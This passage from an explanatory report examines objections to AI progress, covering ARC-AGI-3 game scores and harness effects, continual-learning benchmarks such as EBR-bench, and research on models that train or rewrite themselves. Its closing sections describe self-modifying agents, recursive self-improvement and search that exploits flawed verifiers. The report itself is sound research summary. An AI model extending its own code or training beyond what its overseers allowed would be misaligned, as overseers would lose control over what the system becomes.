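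The most common failure was identifying an effect without working out the rule behind it. In the paint game, Opus had identified by its fourth move that one key turned the container, and by its sixth that another dipped it, but it never combined the two to copy the pattern.

The models also mistook the games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, and elsewhere the two models treated games as Tetris, Frogger or Sokoban and wasted moves testing whether those rules applied. This is what we would expect if models only recall what resembles their training data.

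Finally, a model could win a level without understanding it. Opus finished the first level of one game in 37 moves while acting on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The second level required matching and pushing shapes, but Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

Some of these failures may have come from the standard harness, which discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and so made it hard to combine two discoveries. But this can't explain all of them, because GPT-5.6 Sol still scored only 38.3% on the easier public games when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning.

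### How the scores rose

Scores rose quickly over the summer. Sol set a record of 7.8% on the private games in early July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% two weeks later, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). GPT-6 Astra followed in September. The table gives scores on the private games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. The adapter is the harness, described earlier, that preserves a model's hidden reasoning between requests. The later figures come from ARC Prize's *Results* and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

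| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | With adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March | 0.4% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

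With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Once the best models understood a game, they generally played it about as efficiently as people do. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected that an AI might solve the games but need many more actions than people.

Astra's notes partly show how it did this. For each game, it invented a shorthand to record where things were, what the controls did and what it planned to do. One plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stood for mechanisms of different colours. Another note recorded the turn number, the player's position, and that the player was carrying nothing and facing west. The Decoder reported that Opus 5 had done something similar in July, when it wrote equations for reflections in a game. These notes are quite good evidence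 against the recall objection because, although the models had encountered algebra in training, they had to work out for themselves which quantities mattered in a game they had never seen.

Smaller models are still far behind. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8% in October, although it scored 61.3% on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. A model can evidently be fairly good at finding a rule in examples it is given and still be poor at finding one by experiment.

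### Two ways to read the harness gap

Astra's two scores are 37 points apart. The 62.7% it scored with the standard harness may be the better measure of its general ability. This reading fits ARC Prize's view that a future AGI should manage with that harness.

The other reading is that the standard harness makes the model forget its earlier reasoning. A tester in San Francisco could remember what she had been thinking one move earlier, but Astra could do so only if it had written the thought down. OpenAI uses the same memory features in its own products, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* states in a footnote that the two changed settings "do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3".

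I'd put this second reading first for comparisons with people, since human memory comes with the player.

ARC Prize's breakdown of Astra's runs supports this. With the standard harness, Astra scored from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning its testers allowed. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting. So Astra's record-keeping probably held it back under the standard harness more than its ability to work out the games did.

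The models' ranking also depends on the harness. Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with the standard harness but loses by two points with the adapter.

Other harnesses supply much more than memory, including strategies developed by people. Before launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games and then tried them on the rest. The strategies did not carry over reliably. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6's score rose from zero to 97.1% on a version of one game, but on another it scored zero with or without the harness.

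In July, Zeng, Wang and colleagues reported more success in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Their harness makes a model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, it scored 99% without changing the models' weights. The score somewhat overstates the system's ability, because it covers only the public games and the team reran any game that scored below 80 with a second model and kept the better result. Even so, the models could evidently do most of the work of learning the games once somebody had given them a method.

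Astra seems to need less of that help. When ARC Prize gave it a harness in which it could run code, Astra wrote its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat, one for moving patrols, and a fourth to check its predictions against the screen.

A good harness can also greatly improve a cheaper model's results. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of ARC Prize's 2026 competition. It ran an open Chinese model on a single graphics card for nine hours, without internet access. The agent kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts, and the model's weights were never trained on the test games. Frieder credits many separate design choices, so the score reflects the engineering as much as the model.

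### What the games cost

Astra's best run with the adapter cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. Its best run with the standard harness cost $26,098, or about $475 a game. ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, plus the $5 bonus for finishing. If they finished 42% of attempts, as they did on the public games, each finished game cost about $35. Astra was roughly ten times as expensive as people, though the gap may be smaller on the private games, which people find harder.

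ARC Prize also worked out the energy that a player's brain uses, which costs less than a tenth of a cent per game at household electricity prices. The gap looks enormous on this measure because the running cost of a brain is being compared with the retail price of a commercial service. The wage comparison is more relevant to anyone choosing between hiring a person and using a model.

The official score doesn't include any of this. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that efficiency could mean using less data, time or computing power, or taking less risk, but it uses the number of actions as a single measure for all of them. Astra learns these games more efficiently than people do when measured by actions, but less efficiently when measured by cost. ARC Prize's definition of AGI requires learning "as efficiently as a human can", so whether Astra meets it on these games depends on which measure we use.

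### Why a perfect score is not proof of AGI

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it warned that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same move in the same situation always has the same effect. Most jobs are not like that. A new manager has to deal with people who change their minds, and may never find out whether a decision was right.

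This is consistent with ARC Prize's earlier position, though sceptics might call it moving the goalposts. When ARC Prize published its human data in April, it wrote: "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." To meet its definition of AGI, a system must be able to learn simple games that ordinary people can learn, but a system that does so may still be unable to learn many other things.

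It is also unclear how unfamiliar the games still were by the autumn. The private games differ by design from the public ones, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the scores. But developers could have trained models on large numbers of invented games in the same format, as ARC Prize suspects they did with the earlier puzzles. OpenAI's footnote covers only the harness, not the training. Models from three companies passed 97% within about ten weeks, which could reflect general progress, practice on similar games, or both.

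Even with that doubt, the claim that models can only recall is now hard to defend. In January, Chollet and colleagues wrote that the reasoning of AI systems depended on how well their training covered the subject. Eight months later, a model worked out the rules of new games in fewer moves than most successful human players. It remains plausible that models learn quickly only where they can experiment easily and soon find out whether they have succeeded. ARC-AGI-3 cannot test this, because all its games allow both. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, and according to Faisal, its tasks will require new ideas as well as known ones.

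## Testing whether a model keeps what it learns

The objection is that models lack continual learning, the ability to gain knowledge or skill from experience after training and keep it. For example, a model that has worked out one of the games in ARC-AGI-3 would have to start again in a new session if it didn't have its notes from the earlier one, because its weights stay fixed.

### The objection

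Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers for the Dwarkesh Podcast, called continual learning "a huge bottleneck" in his essay *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*. When the essay came out in June, he had probably spent more than a hundred hours building small tools on top of language models to help produce the show, and he had found it hard to get "normal humanlike labor" out of the models. He thought this difficulty, rather than stodgy managers, was why large companies had not rebuilt their work around models.

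Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel that October that we should think of an agent as "almost like an employee or an intern that you would hire". In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Willison quotes him as adding that agents could not yet do such a person's work. The comparison is demanding because interns learn on the job. An intern is often more trouble than help in the first week, but firms accept this because by the third month the intern knows where everything is and what the boss dislikes. According to *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Demis Hassabis had also named memory as a key missing capability that August.

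By the end of 2025, AI companies were paying suppliers to build practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* argues that this practice is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't. People don't need to practise on every piece of software they might ever use. The argument is a little too simple, because a model that learned slowly at work would still benefit from practising first, as apprentices do. But Patel is right that heavy spending on practice suggests the companies were not relying on their models to learn these skills later.

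### The zero for memory storage

Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero out of ten for storing long-term memories. Four of the points are for linking unrelated things, three for remembering the gist of stories and events, and three for exact recall. In one test, the tester introduces the model to several fictional people, with details such as their jobs and hobbies, and after "48 hours' worth of experiences" asks which of them is the botanist. Other tests require the model to describe the main conflict in a film from last weekend, or to produce a balance sheet in the format the user explained earlier in the week.

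These tests are hard because the questions must come in a new session and the tester must switch off external tools, such as internet search and, presumably, a file of notes. Under those conditions, a model with fixed weights and an empty context window has nowhere to store the botanist's name, so it would score zero however intelligent it was. The result mostly reflects how developers run models, and it doesn't show how well GPT-5 would have done with a file of notes.

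The rules are still fair for comparing models with human memory, since a psychologist giving a memory test would also take away the person's notebook. Khoja, who worked on the definition, and Hiscott think memory storage is the one gap that ordinary engineering probably won't close. They expect it to take a breakthrough about as big as the first reasoning models. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a public model would score above 95% on the whole definition by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

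### Five ways to make learning last

Suppose Lena edits a podcast with a model's help. On Monday she tells the model never to start a clip halfway through a joke, and she wants it to still remember this in March.

The simplest method is to keep every conversation in a longer context window, so that Monday's instruction is still there. But the window has a limit, and each request costs more as the text grows. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that so much text can overload the model's attention, and they think the method fails for tasks that need days or weeks of history. A longer context can also lower a model's performance. When the research group Epoch AI let models keep several hundred thousand more tokens (words or parts of words) while playing a board game, GPT-5.5's score fell by 13.3 percentage points, while Claude Fable 5's rose by 11.9.

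An agent can instead write notes to a file and read them at the start of the next session. Lena's rule would fit on one line. This method takes little computation, and she can check and correct the file herself. But the model has to identify what is worth writing down and revise old notes that turn out to be wrong. Some of what an experienced editor knows, such as when a pause has gone on too long, is also hard to put into words.

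With retrieval, software saves past conversations or documents in a large store, searches it for each new request, and adds the closest matches to the context window. The store can be far bigger than the window, but the search can miss relevant material. If Lena asks in March for a trailer, the software may not find a comment about clips, although the same rule obviously applies. Hendrycks and colleagues add that retrieval mainly fetches facts from a database, and that relying on it hides the lack of a memory that grows out of experience.

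Developers can also collect new material every few months and train the next model on it. This changes the weights and can bring large improvements. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the best models were winning more than 90% of games at the easiest setting of the card game *Slay the Spire*, which models could barely beat some months earlier. This shows that newer models play better than older ones, but not that any model improved by playing. Retraining also comes too late for Lena, and a developer who trains one model for millions of customers has little reason to include her opinion about jokes.

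The last method is to update the weights while people use the model. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested in 2025 that a model's weights might change even during a single conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a version that needs less computation, in which a small add-on set of weights keeps adjusting and the main network stays fixed. The coding company Cursor has trained its Composer model on data from real users' sessions, with updates as often as every five hours. Coding gives fairly clear signals, such as whether the user kept the change. In most other work it is hard to tell which parts of a conversation the model should imitate. A model that keeps changing is also harder to test for safety, because the version in use is no longer the one that was tested.

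### Catastrophic forgetting

Developers are careful about updating weights mainly because of catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material destroys an ability the model already had. This happens because the same weights serve many purposes.

A very small model shows how training on a new fact can make a model lose an old one. A café sells coffee and cake together for $5. The model predicts the price of an order by adding one weight for coffee and one for cake, and training on this deal sets the weights to 2 and 3. We then train it on the fact that coffee alone costs $4. This raises the coffee weight from 2 to 4 but leaves the cake weight at 3, because the new example contains no cake. The model now gets coffee right but prices the deal at 4 + 3 = $7, although it still costs $5.

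Weights of 4 and 1 would have given both prices correctly, so the model could have fit both facts. But training on the new examples alone did not lower the cake weight. Training on the old and new examples together would have produced the right weights.

Developers can do the same with a large model by mixing old training material with the new, but this is expensive to repeat after every conversation. They can also change only the weights that respond most strongly to the new material, so that less of what the model already knows is damaged. Careless retraining can make a model lose abilities unrelated to the new material. People may forget a language they haven't spoken for twenty years, but learning a new filing system rarely makes an office worker forget how to do long division.

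### A board game played ten times

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* tests whether practice improves a model at one particular task. *Earthborne Rangers* is a board game, played mostly with cards, about exploring a wilderness and completing missions. Epoch AI chose it because few people know it, so models are unlikely to have memorised good play, and because it needs little spatial reasoning. The benchmark uses the first five days of the game's story, which take an experienced person two to four hours. A player can complete up to 21 objectives.

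A model plays these five days ten times. It has the rulebook but has to discover the objectives itself. Its score is the better of its last two playthroughs. When the text in the context window reaches 250,000 tokens, software replaces it with a summary (the Fable models have a higher limit). This happens several times in each playthrough, so the model has to write specific details in its notes to keep them.

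A high score alone doesn't show learning, because a strong model might play well without practice. Comparing the first games with the last would also be unreliable, since a model may play the early games carelessly if they don't count. Epoch AI therefore runs the model separately with only two playthroughs and tells it to score as high as possible from the start. The learning score is the model's result after the long run minus its result in the short one. For example, a model that completes 12 objectives after the long run and 9 in the short one has a learning score of 3.

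The first results, published in July in Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), showed no improvement in Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, even over 30 playthroughs. The newer models outscored those from a year earlier only because they started higher.

The models struggled partly because of a rule about fatigue. A player loses cards from their deck when something in the wilderness tires them, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round to fatigue and gets about 15 rounds in a day. Random play loses 3.5 cards a round and lasts about five rounds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round and lasted fewer than eight rounds, because they chased objectives and left dangerous animals alone. They also kept choosing similar decks, although the strongest deck might allow twice the score of the weakest and they could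 use most of their games to experiment.

Epoch AI then gave the models a strategy guide by an experienced player, and they completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives. This suggests that bad note-taking was not the whole problem, as the models couldn't make full use of good notes either. (A later guide with more explicit step-by-step instructions helped more.)

To measure human performance, Epoch AI recruited 15 players from its researchers' personal and professional networks. They earned $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, with bonuses for high scores, including one labelled "better than AI" for reaching 10 of the 21 objectives. They used a text interface much like the models' and, like the models, had up to ten playthroughs. Two players dropped out, and the best of the others completed all 21 objectives. The players were not typical of the public, and some already knew the game.

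Epoch AI could not make people forget what they had learned and start again, so it compared their last two playthroughs with their first two. This may exaggerate how much they learned, since they knew the early playthroughs would not count. But Epoch AI reviewed the recordings and found that people had tried hard from the beginning.

In July Epoch AI also paid an outside firm, Generality Labs, to audit the benchmark. The auditors praised the game but thought the setup held models back. They found that the agents' notes contained contradictions and were full of irrelevant anecdotes, and they suggested making the agents reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI refused because keeping notes in order is part of the ability it wants to measure. I think that's the right decision for a test of learning at work, since employees have to organise their own notes, but a low score may underestimate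 what a model could do with a better setup.

Then GPT-6 Astra got perfect scores in more than half of its attempts. It had found a card that let it avoid much of the fatigue and travel. Earlier models had used the card without discovering what it could do, and the best human player had also exploited it. Epoch AI banned the card in September because it wanted to measure learning across the whole game and thought the card tested only whether a model could find "one weird trick". Finding the trick was still an achievement, but a player can remember it with one line of notes.

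The learning scores rose in the autumn. In July they had been zero or negative, within the margin of error. By October, Epoch AI reported that in one experimental setting Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, and that other leading models gained two or three. In a later analysis, *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans on EBR-bench*, Ou names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over the ten games. Ou does not list Opus 5.5, perhaps because its gain came from a different setting.

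If the developers had trained these models on the game, both the short-run and long-run scores would rise, so subtracting one from the other would remove most of the benefit. Training models to take better notes would raise the learning score, but then the models really would be better at learning from practice. The human figure is the less reliable part of the comparison. If it is a bit too high, the best models may be even closer to people than "almost as much" implies, at least in this one game and with this small group.

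### Learning during a day of work

ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* covers much more varied work. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, built 134 tasks in six areas. Each task is long enough to occupy a leading model for at least 12 hours. *EdgeBench* measures how much the agent's work improves over that time as it gets the kind of feedback a human expert would get, such as failed software tests and experimental results.

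Average performance almost exactly followed an S-shaped curve on a logarithmic scale (R² = 0.998, where 1 is a perfect fit). Learning speed appeared to double about every three months across model generations. The close fit is less impressive because averaging over many tasks smooths out the ones on which an agent learned nothing. An agent's score will also rise if it makes fifty attempts and keeps the best, whether or not it understands why that attempt worked.

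EdgeBench is therefore good evidence that models can use feedback during a long task, but it doesn't test whether they keep what they learned for the next task. EBR-bench is a better test of the effect of practice because it has a separate run for comparison, but it covers only one game.

### Whether notes count as learning

Some people think that notes and retrieval are workarounds that never become skill. Hendrycks and colleagues call them "capability contortions", because a model uses a strength, its large context window, to cover for a missing ability. Similarly, a person can carry excellent instructions for riding a bicycle and still fall off, because a cyclist relies on skill rather than on consulting instructions.

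The other side says that lasting improvement in behaviour matters, not where the lesson is stored. If Lena's model never again cuts into a joke, she has no reason to care whether the rule is in its weights or in a text file. A hospital ward can likewise learn even though its nurses rely on handover notes to find out what happened before their shift.

I find the second view more convincing as an answer to Patel, whose complaint was about getting useful work done. The autumn results on EBR-bench show that some models get better at a task by doing it, which none of the models in the July report did. Patel had predicted in December 2025 that AI companies would make real progress on continual learning within a year, but that reaching the human level might take another five to ten years. The first view is stronger for skills that can't be written down. The July experiment with the strategy guide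 supports it, since an expert's advice did not make the models play like an expert.

Some further tests would help to separate the two views:

- **Play a later part of the story.** The full game runs for 20 to 25 days, and the benchmark uses only the first five. An agent could practise on those and then play day six with its notes. If the notes contain only a recipe for the opening, it should do no better than a beginner. If it has learned to manage fatigue, the advantage should carry over.
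- **Put other work in between.** EBR-bench repeats one game without interruption. The agent could spend two days on unrelated jobs before the scored games, much as the Hendrycks tests require, and keep the notes from all of them in the same place.
- **Keep going for longer.** People can need dozens of playthroughs to master this game. Epoch AI tried 18 playthroughs instead of ten and found little extra benefit, but it dropped those runs in September, before the models that learn best came out. If Fable 5.2 also stopped improving after ten games, that would suggest its notes had taken it as far as they could.
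- **Measure the effort.** Practice usually makes a skill quicker for people as well as better, because they stop having to think about each step. An agent that relies on notes has to read them every time, and the file tends to grow. If a practised agent needed fewer tokens per game while its score held steady, it would be hard to call its notes a mere workaround.

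## Testing whether a model can train itself

An agent can get better at a board game by keeping notes, but its model stays the same. People who say that models cannot improve themselves often have in mind a more ambitious kind of improvement, in which an AI builds a better AI, which then builds an even better one.

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the classic case that this could happen. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". In an earlier version of the argument, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), he wrote that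 the important thing would be to give such machines "the aim of serving human beings".

Good's argument starts from a machine that is already better than everyone at everything, so it doesn't show whether a present-day model can improve itself. It also doesn't settle whether repeated improvements would level off or lead to an explosion. Suppose the first new machine is 10 points better than its designer on some scale, and each later improvement is half the size of the one before. The gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their total never exceeds 20. If each improvement is instead slightly bigger than the last, the total has no such ceiling.

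AI can already help improve AI in several ways. A model can change its own weights, an agent can rewrite its own harness, and a model can improve the code and chips it runs on. (Models also do some of the research at AI companies, which is a separate question.) These are easy to confuse. For example, an agent might double its score on programming tasks by writing itself a better file editor, without any change to its model's weights.

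### Changing the weights

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduces SEAL, a system in which a model writes its own training material. In the main experiment, the model has to learn a short passage well enough to answer questions about it after the passage is removed.

1. The model reads the passage and writes a list of things that follow from it.
2. Software trains a copy of the model on the passage and the list, changing only a small add-on set of weights.
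3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The software repeats this with five different lists. It then trains the model to write more like the list that produced the best copy.

Before this training, the model, which has about 7 billion weights, answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Training on the passages alone raised that to only 33.5%. Adding the model's own lists raised it to 39.7%, and after the model had two rounds of practice at writing lists, its new ones raised it to 47.0%. Lists by GPT-4.1, a much bigger model, gave 46.3%, so the small model had learned to write lists that helped it about as much as GPT-4.1's did.

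In another experiment, an even smaller model chose how to train itself on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, including whether to use rotated copies of the examples and how fast to adjust its weights. It succeeded in 29 of 40 attempts (72.5%), compared with 20% before it had been trained to make these choices. The test was small, with eight puzzles and five attempts at each. Zweiger and colleagues had also selected puzzles that the model could solve with the right settings, and with the best settings designed by people, it solved all of them.

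SEAL had clear limits. The gains shrank after two rounds, and learning new passages gradually damaged what the model had learned from earlier ones. Each list took 30 to 45 seconds to assess, because the software had to train and test a whole copy of the model. SEAL also relied on questions and answers that people had written for every passage.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model without questions written by people. The model writes a short Python program and an input for it, and software runs the program to get the output, which makes a puzzle with a definite answer. The model then has to predict the output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. The software discards programs that crash, use risky functions or give different outputs when run twice.

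The same model proposes puzzles and solves them, and training rewards it for both. As the solver, it gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer. As the proposer, it gets 1 minus the share of attempts that succeed, or 0 if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. A puzzle that the model solves once in eight attempts gives the proposer a reward of 0.875, and one it solves seven times gives 0.125. This pushes the model to propose puzzles that it can only just solve.

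The process began with a single program, which returned its input unchanged. A 7-billion-weight model that had already specialised in code raised its average score on standard coding tests by 5.0 points, to 61.6%. Its average on mathematics tests rose by 15.2 points, to 39.1%, although it never practised on mathematics problems during this training. Its combined average was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 examples selected by people. Some models trained on human-selected mathematics problems did better on the mathematics tests, scoring above 41%.

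Larger models gained more, with versions of 3, 7 and 14 billion weights improving by about 6, 10 and 13 points overall. But "zero data" only describes this stage of training. The model had already learned from an enormous amount of human text and code, and its improvement in mathematics may partly come from making better use of that knowledge.

Both systems get a rather crude signal from each attempt. If a model writes fifty lines of code with one mistake, a pass-or-fail reward doesn't show which line was wrong. The software could often provide much more information, such as an error message. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method that uses this information.

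In one example, the model is asked to write a function that returns the numbers from 1 to *n*. It writes one that includes *n*, and the feedback is "Don't include n." The software puts this feedback into the context window and calculates how likely the same model would be to write each token of its original answer. Most tokens are about as likely as before, but the ones that make the function include *n* become much less likely. Training then moves the model's predictions towards these revised ones, so it is more likely to get the function right without the feedback.

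The training signal for each token is

log [P(token given the question and the feedback) / P(token given the question alone)],

where both probabilities also take into account the answer so far. If the feedback cuts a token's probability from 80% to 10%, the signal is log(0.125), or about −2.1. If the probability doesn't change, the signal is zero. A widely used alternative, GRPO, gives every token in an answer the same signal, which is the answer's reward minus the average reward for a group of attempts. When all the attempts fail, that difference is zero and the model learns nothing. SDPO can still learn from the error messages.

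On competitive programming problems, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 48.8% when trained with SDPO and 41.2% with an improved version of GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. However, GRPO was ahead on biology questions after five hours of training. SDPO's advantage grew with model size, which makes sense because the method relies on the model's ability to use feedback to identify its own mistakes.

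### Rewriting the harness

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a theoretical program, the Gödel machine, that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are practically impossible for an agent built on a language model. For instance, nobody can prove that a new search tool won't make the agent perform worse. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests changes instead.

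The system starts with one simple coding agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. In each round, it picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few children. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks and gets more if it does well enough. It joins the archive as long as it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. The best agent's ancestors included two that had scored worse than their own parents, so the system would not have found it if the archive had kept only improvements.

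After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a set of tasks from real software projects, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. The agent had given itself an editor that could change a few lines instead of replacing a whole file, and had started making several attempts at a task and choosing the best. On a second benchmark, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The SWE-bench result may also be somewhat too high, because it too was measured on tasks that guided the search.

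The model inside the agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, didn't change. When the researchers replaced it with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent scored 19.0% and the evolved one 59.5%, so the improvements worked with a model they were not designed for. There was also some evidence that the process was recursive, with better agents making better changes. In a comparison run where the original agent did all the editing, progress slowed much sooner.

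This works because editing an agent is a programming task. An agent that got better at writing poetry wouldn't necessarily get better at rewriting its own code. The Darwin Gödel Machine also relied on a fixed procedure, designed by people, to turn test results into instructions for the next change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made that procedure part of the code the agent can edit. It is probably the strongest successor so far, because it also worked outside programming.

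On the task of predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, the new system's score rose from zero to 71%, compared with 63% for an existing reviewing agent. The zero is misleading because the first agent failed only by giving its answers in the wrong format. On designing rewards for training a simulated robot, the new system's score rose from 0.060 to 0.372. The unmodified Darwin Gödel Machine typically scored zero on both tasks. After people adapted it to each task by hand, the remaining gap between its scores and the new system's was not statistically significant. The new system therefore did for itself roughly what human engineers had done for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

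*Hyperagents* also directly tests whether a system gets better at improving. The researchers freeze the part of an agent that makes changes, let it produce up to 50 new agents for an unfamiliar task, and measure how much better the best one is than the starting point. On grading answers to Olympiad mathematics problems, the original version typically produced no improvement. A version that had evolved on paper-review and robotics tasks, where it developed methods such as keeping a memory and tracking performance, produced a large improvement. But Zhang and colleagues say they haven't shown self-accelerating improvement, which would require each generation to gain more than the one before. They ran the system for a limited time on fixed tasks.

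Other successors change how the search works. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) compares several agents' attempts at the same task before editing, whereas earlier systems looked at one agent's failure. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes, scores an agent by how well its descendants perform, and Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools during a task. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists later results of 56.7% and 78.3% on a 60-task version of SWE-bench. But these systems used different models, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from better self-editing.

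### Improving the code and chips

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that improves programs by trial and selection. A user provides a problem, a first program and an evaluator that scores programs automatically. A fast Gemini model and a more capable one suggest changes, the evaluator runs each new program, and the best ones become starting points for further changes. The models' weights stay fixed throughout. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) notes this when explaining why it uses the same approach.

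AlphaEvolve, which uses Gemini, found a way to speed up a matrix calculation used in training Gemini by 23%, which reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%. Gemini therefore helped to speed up its own training, but this feedback loop is weak. The two figures imply that the calculation took up only about 5% of training time, so even reducing its running time to zero would have saved only about 5%. Halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of 1%. Faster training also doesn't by itself make a better model, although a company can use the time saved for more training.

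Google has since relied on the system more. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that engineers regularly use it to design the company's AI chips, and that the next generation includes one of its circuits. In two days, the system also found better rules for what to keep in fast memory, which had previously taken people months. *ForgeKernel* (2026) makes the loop more explicit for the small programs that run on AI chips by making the program from one run the reference to beat in the next. In one experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 worked for about 24 hours on each generation.

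AlphaEvolve is less independent than it can look. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts worked for many months to specify what they wanted, because they discovered hidden constraints only when the system returned something useless. Specifying the problem can take much longer than the search, which may take days.

### Limits and replies

Self-improvement depends on telling good results from bad ones. Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly, and a verifier accepts 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, it accepts 36 right ones and 12 wrong ones. If the model trains only on the accepted answers, 75% of its training material is right, rather than 40%, so the verifier is useful even though it makes mistakes. The verifier also doesn't have to be able to answer the questions itself, just as you can check a completed sudoku without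 being able to solve one.

This advantage can disappear if the model is its own verifier. If it now answers 95% of questions correctly but accepts 85% of its mistakes because it finds them convincing, about 95.3% of the accepted answers are right, barely better than before. *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* (Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) cites research on this "generation-verification gap", which found that fixed loops become less effective once a model's ability to solve tasks outpaces its ability to judge its answers.

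The usual reply is to have something outside the model check its work, as Absolute Zero does with Python. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) supports this with the more general point that replaying a stored history gives a system no new independent information, whereas a new test may. But an outside verifier can have flaws too, and a powerful search tends to find them. One precaution, used in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), is to recheck the result with a more exact method. AlphaEvolve used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers, to search for a better bound on how fast computers can multiply large matrices. The researchers then repeated the check with exact fractions, so that rounding errors could not be mistaken for an improvement.

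Verifiers are much harder to build for work such as writing biographies or managing staff. *Hyperagents* scored its system's paper reviews against past human decisions, so the system learned to agree with reviewers, who may be wrong.

Another worry is model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models get worse with each generation. Rare things tend to disappear first. Suppose you have a bag of ten marbles, each a different colour. You draw one, note its colour and put it back. After doing this ten times, you fill a new bag with ten marbles matching the colours you noted. On average, the new bag has between six and seven colours. If you keep repeating this with each new bag, you eventually have a single colour, because a colour that disappears can't come back. In a language model, the lost colours might be unusual words or little-known facts.

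If you add the new marbles to the old bag instead of replacing it, every colour survives. Developers can likewise keep the original human text and add model-written text to it. The systems above have some similar protection. SEAL trains on the original passage as well as the model's list. Absolute Zero prompts its model for puzzles that differ from earlier ones, and uses Python's answers to keep false solutions from building up. So model collapse is a strong argument against training on unfiltered output alone, but a much weaker one against training on checked output mixed with real data.

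Researchers disagree more about what a model gains from reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earned a reward. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after this training. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models solved more problems when given many attempts. The study concluded that training had made solutions the original models could already produce more likely, without adding new ones.

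A hypothetical set of 100 problems shows how that can happen. The original model has a 5% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while the trained model always solves the same 60 and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 60 and the original solves about 5. With 100 attempts per problem, the original solves about 99 and the trained model still solves 60. In this example, training has made the model far more reliable but reduced the range of problems it can solve.

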